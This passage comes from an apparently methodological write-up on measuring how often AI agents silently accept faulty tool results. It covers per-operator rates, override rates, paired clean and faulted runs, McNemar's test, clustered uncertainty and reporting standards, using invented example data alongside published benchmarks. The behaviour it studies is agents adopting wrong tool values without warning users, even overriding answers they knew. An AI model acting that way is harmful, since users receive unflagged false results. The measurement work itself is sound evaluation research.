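| Operator | Tasks | Runs with delivery | Silent acceptances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small offset | 15 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Sign flip | 5 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Both | 20 | 160 | 64 | 40% |

With five offset tasks and 15 sign-flip tasks, the overall rate would be 20%. Readers need the separate offset and sign-flip rates, not just the 40% overall rate, to calculate this or to estimate the rate for a tool whose faults are mostly small errors. Experimenters should therefore report a rate for each operator and plausibility tier, and the number of runs it is based on.

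Across the four operators in *SSCBench*, agents adopted the faulty value in 386 of 498 runs (78%). Rates by operator range from 59% for the wrong payment category to 100% for the impossible return date. The operator that changes an ordered item has only 58 runs, while the others have roughly 150 each, so it affects the pooled rate less for reasons unrelated to how often such errors occur.

The mix of faults delivered can differ from the mix the experimenter chose. Tao and Yin, for example, scheduled numerical and semantic faults almost evenly, but uneven delivery in the Claude Haiku 4.5 tests produced a mix of 40% numerical and 60% semantic faults. If a report needs a single headline rate, the experimenter should choose a weight for each fault type before seeing the results and apply it to that type's rate, so that uneven delivery cannot change the weights.

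### Questions the agent can already answer

Using a tool's value for a fact the agent doesn't know is not by itself an error. People give an agent a revenue tool because the agent doesn't know the revenue. If the ledger is closed and nothing else in the agent's context contradicts 459,000, a careful accountant would report the same figure.

Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is adoption measured only on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows means for the plausible faults.

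| Tool | Adoption | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The 56.4% is better evidence of overreliance than the 68.0%, because in those runs the model gave up an answer it could produce itself. The 68.0% also includes questions on which the model had little choice but to trust the search. Without search, the models were right in about 55% of their attempts. If they knew the answers to about that share of the questions, they must have adopted the wrong answer on roughly 80% of the rest.

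Restricting the items can remove an apparent pattern. Web-search adoption differs by 17 points between fast-changing facts and facts that never change, but the override rate, which uses only the restricted items, differs by about 2 points (56.1% against 53.9%). Most of the 17-point gap probably came from fast-changing questions whose current answers the models didn't know.

The choice of which documents to count can even reverse a comparison. When Qwen3-30B reasoned before answering, its adoption of the sub-agent's false claims fell from 42.2% to 32.5%, but its override rate, which counts only documents the model knows, rose from 21.5% to 24.0%. The model may know different documents with and without reasoning, so the two override rates may not cover the same ones. To compare models fairly, the experimenter can also report an override rate for the documents that all of them know, though these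 will tend to be the easiest.

Lucky guesses can also make an item look known. Yang and colleagues ran a further test in which a sub-agent reported on a long document and the agent answered a question with four options. An agent that guessed would be right at least twice in three attempts on about 16% of the questions:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

One of the seven models in this test answered only 28.3% of questions correctly without the report, barely better than guessing. Its override rate was 93.9%, but many of the answers it gave up may have been guesses, which are reasonable to give up after reading a report. Requiring three correct attempts at each question would reduce the share of questions a guesser passes to 1.6%. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice would reduce it further.

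When the data are invented, no model can already know the answers, so there are no items from which to calculate an override rate. The experimenter can instead report how often the agent adopted the faulty result in runs where it saw enough counterevidence before answering.

### Tasks solved in clean runs

Some experimenters keep only the tasks that the agent solves when the tool works. This shows that the agent can do the task with correct data, but not that it knows the answer without the tool, so the resulting rate is not an override rate.

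Suppose the agent in the invented dataset solves 16 of the 20 tasks in a clean run. Those 16 tasks have 44 silent acceptances in 128 runs with delivery, or 34.4%. The other four have 20 in 32, or 62.5%. Excluding those four tasks lowers the overall rate from 40% to 34.4%.

The restriction makes it easier to attribute a wrong answer in a faulted run to the fault, and it removes tasks with broken instructions or a wrong answer key. But it also removes difficult tasks, where agents may have the most trouble checking a value, so the restricted rate is weak evidence of how the agent handles faults in tasks it finds hard.

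Keeping only the cases that a model has solved also means that each model is tested on a different set. In *SSCBench*, 18 to 22 of the 30 cases remained for each model for the operator that changes an ordered item. The analysis in *SSCBench* therefore also compared the models on only the cases that all of them had solved, and they still differed in when they saw the counterevidence.

Chance affects the selection too. If an agent solves a task half the time, the task has a 50% chance of being selected, and the agent then has a 50% chance of failing the next run even if the tool works correctly. Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces the randomness in its output but doesn't fully remove it. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero received different correctness labels on about 15% of tasks. The experimenter can use one set of clean runs to select the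 tasks and a separate set to compare with the faulted runs. The report should also give the rate for all tasks, so that readers can see how much the selection changed it.

### Pairing clean and faulted runs

To measure how much harm the fault does, the experimenter can pair each of the 200 scheduled faulted runs with a clean run of the same task by the same agent. The outcome compared must be possible in both runs, such as giving the right answer.

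In the invented dataset, the agent gives the right answer in 60 of the 160 runs with delivery, made up of 48 silent corrections and 12 flagged doubts. Suppose it also does so in 36 of the 40 runs without delivery, for a total of 96. The pairs might look like this:

| | Faulted run right | Faulted run not right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run right | 90 | 86 |
| Clean run not right | 6 | 18 |

The share of runs without a right answer rises from 12% (24 of 200) to 52% (104 of 200). The 40-point effect comes entirely from the pairs whose two runs ended differently:

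(86 − 6) / 200 = 40 points

In six pairs, only the faulted run was right, which shows that some results change by chance. An analysis of only the 176 pairs with a right clean run would leave these six out. The faulted run went wrong in 86 of the 176 (49%), but some of those 86 would also have gone wrong in a second clean run. Gurram reports the same kind of share, 286 of 516 pairs (55.4%), along with the 47 pairs in which only the faulted run was right.

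McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the fault had no effect, a pair whose runs ended differently would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In Gurram's data, o3-mini had 12 pairs that were wrong only with the fault and none that were wrong only without it. The probability that 12 fair coins all land the same way is:

2 × (1/2)¹² = 0.0005

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. For GPT-4o-mini, the split was 13 to 8, and fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. The test ignores pairs whose runs ended the same way, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. For o3-mini, 12 of 35 pairs is an effect of 34 percentage points, and a report should give that figure along with the test.

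The 40-point effect in the invented data is an average over all 200 scheduled runs. The fault never reached 40 of those runs, so it cannot have changed them, and its average effect on the other 160 is 40 / 0.8 = 50 points. This calculation requires that delivery depend only on what the agent did before it saw the wrong value.

Gurram reports an effect of 44.7 points for the 376 pairs in which the agent ran at least one tool in the faulted run and none of its calls there failed validation, compared with 22.0 points for all pairs. Gurram treats the larger figure as a description of these runs and not as a causal estimate, for two reasons. The agents in this group made fewer mistakes in the clean runs, with an error rate of 26.3% instead of 52.4%, so the group contains easier tasks or better tool users. The fault itself may also influence whether a later call fails.

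### How uncertain the 40% is

If the 160 runs were independent, the usual formula would give this 95% margin around the silent-acceptance rate:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160) = 7.6 points

But the runs come from only 20 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If the ledger is hard to read in one task, the agent may accept the fault in all eight runs. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of each task end the same way.

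With m runs per task, the design effect shows how much the similarity increases the variance of the rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight runs per task and a within-task correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 160 runs then carry about as much information as 52 independent ones (160 / 3.1). The margin of error grows to 13.4 points, so the 95% interval is about 27% to 53% instead of 32% to 48%.

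A correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task is realistic. Kraishan analysed 374 silent-fault runs from only 24 tasks, and the interval around their 58.8% detection rate is about two and a half times as wide as the formula for independent runs would give. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.38.

New tasks therefore reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs of the same tasks. Here are four versions of the invented experiment, all with a rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.3:

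| Tasks | Delivered runs per task | Total runs | Effective sample | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 52 | 13.4 points |
| 20 | 16 | 320 | 58 | 12.6 points |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 84 | 10.5 points |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 160 | 7.6 points |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the margin of error by less than one percentage point, whereas spreading the original 160 runs over 40 tasks reduces it by almost three. With 20 tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 67 (20 / 0.3), however many times each task is run.

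In practice, the experimenter doesn't need to know the correlation. A bootstrap that resamples tasks takes it into account:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task, and include them twice if the task came up twice.
3. Calculate the rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Yang and colleagues' 40.1% adoption rate for the sub-agent's plausible faults is based on more than 22,000 judgments but only 45 documents. Treating the judgments as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. They instead resampled the documents 2,000 times, which gave an interval of 31.9% to 48.5%, a margin of about 8 points.

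The method also works for comparisons. For the 40-point difference between clean and faulted runs, the experimenter draws tasks and keeps both runs of every pair from each drawn task. This usefully supplements McNemar's test, which treats all 200 pairs as independent and so overstates the strength of the evidence. To compare two agents, the experimenter draws the same tasks for both, so that a difficult task affects both rates.

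Bootstrap resampling fails when every run ends the same way, because each new sample repeats the same result. In one part of *SSCBench*, 0 of 19 runs lacked the counterevidence, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, even though another case might turn out differently. The Wilson interval uses a formula that still works at 0% and 100%. For 0 of 30 runs, each from a different reservation, it is 0% to 11%. *SSCBench* uses it where each customer record or reservation contributes a single run. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few tasks, and even 20 tasks count as few.

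Reporting results by operator, tier and model involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Yang and colleagues made 154 comparisons when they tested reliability and source labels on search results. Even if no label had any effect, about eight comparisons would be expected to fall below the usual 5% threshold. They used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. Labelling results as coming from Reddit reduced adoption by an average of 2.2 points, with a p-value of 0.003 before correction, but the effect was not significant after correction.

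### What to report

The table lists the details needed to interpret an acceptance rate, both for the invented dataset and for two published rates that look similar. The first is the 35.5% adoption rate for plausible code-executor faults from Yang and colleagues. The second is the 41.2% of silent corruptions that agents did not treat as a problem (100% minus the 58.8% in Kraishan).

| Item | Invented dataset | Yang and colleagues, code executor | Kraishan, silent corruption |
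|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 40% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| What counts | Faulty value used, no warning | Faulty value in the final answer, with or without a warning | No sign in the agent's next words that it saw a problem |
| Denominator | 160 runs with delivery | All 12,600 scheduled runs | 374 runs with delivery, of 384 scheduled |
| Faults | 75% small offsets, 25% sign flips | Every number changed by a factor of up to 2, half with the sign reversed | A number moved by 20–60%, a list item dropped or a field replaced |
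| Repetition | Every call | Every successful execution | One call |
| Tasks | 20, none dropped | 300 single calculations | 24 tasks with several steps |
| Available evidence | Open ledger | The agent's own arithmetic | Later calls return correct data |
| Agents | One | 14 models, equal weight | Six models, with half the scheduled runs from two Claude models |
| Clean runs | 12% without a right answer | 0.2% wrong, in six of the models | 26.8% with a reported problem |
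| Labelling | Two people, with agreement for each label | A program that compares numbers | A language-model judge, κ = 0.69 against one person |
| 95% interval | 27–53%, allowing for repeated tasks | 32.3–39.0%, resampling problems | 28.8–54.3%, resampling tasks |

The two published rates do not establish which set of agents was more trusting, because a different counting rule can make the same agent appear much more trusting. On the invented dataset, the counting rule for the code executor gives 84 / 200, or 42%. The closest equivalent to Kraishan's rule counts every run without a warning, including the silent corrections, and gives 112 / 160, or 70%. Kraishan's judge read what the agent wrote after the tool return, so any doubts the agent wrote there but never passed on to the user would lower this figure.

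The two studies also use different faults. Kraishan's changes to numbers keep the sign, while half of those in the code executor reverse it. Among the code-executor faults that keep the sign, mean adoption was 56.3%, which would put the code-executor study's rate above Kraishan's instead of below it.

Kraishan has released the full run records, so other researchers could label the value each agent used and calculate an adoption rate. That would make the counting rules more similar, but the tasks, faults and models would still differ. A direct comparison would require running the same agents on both sets of tasks and reporting results separately for each kind of fault.
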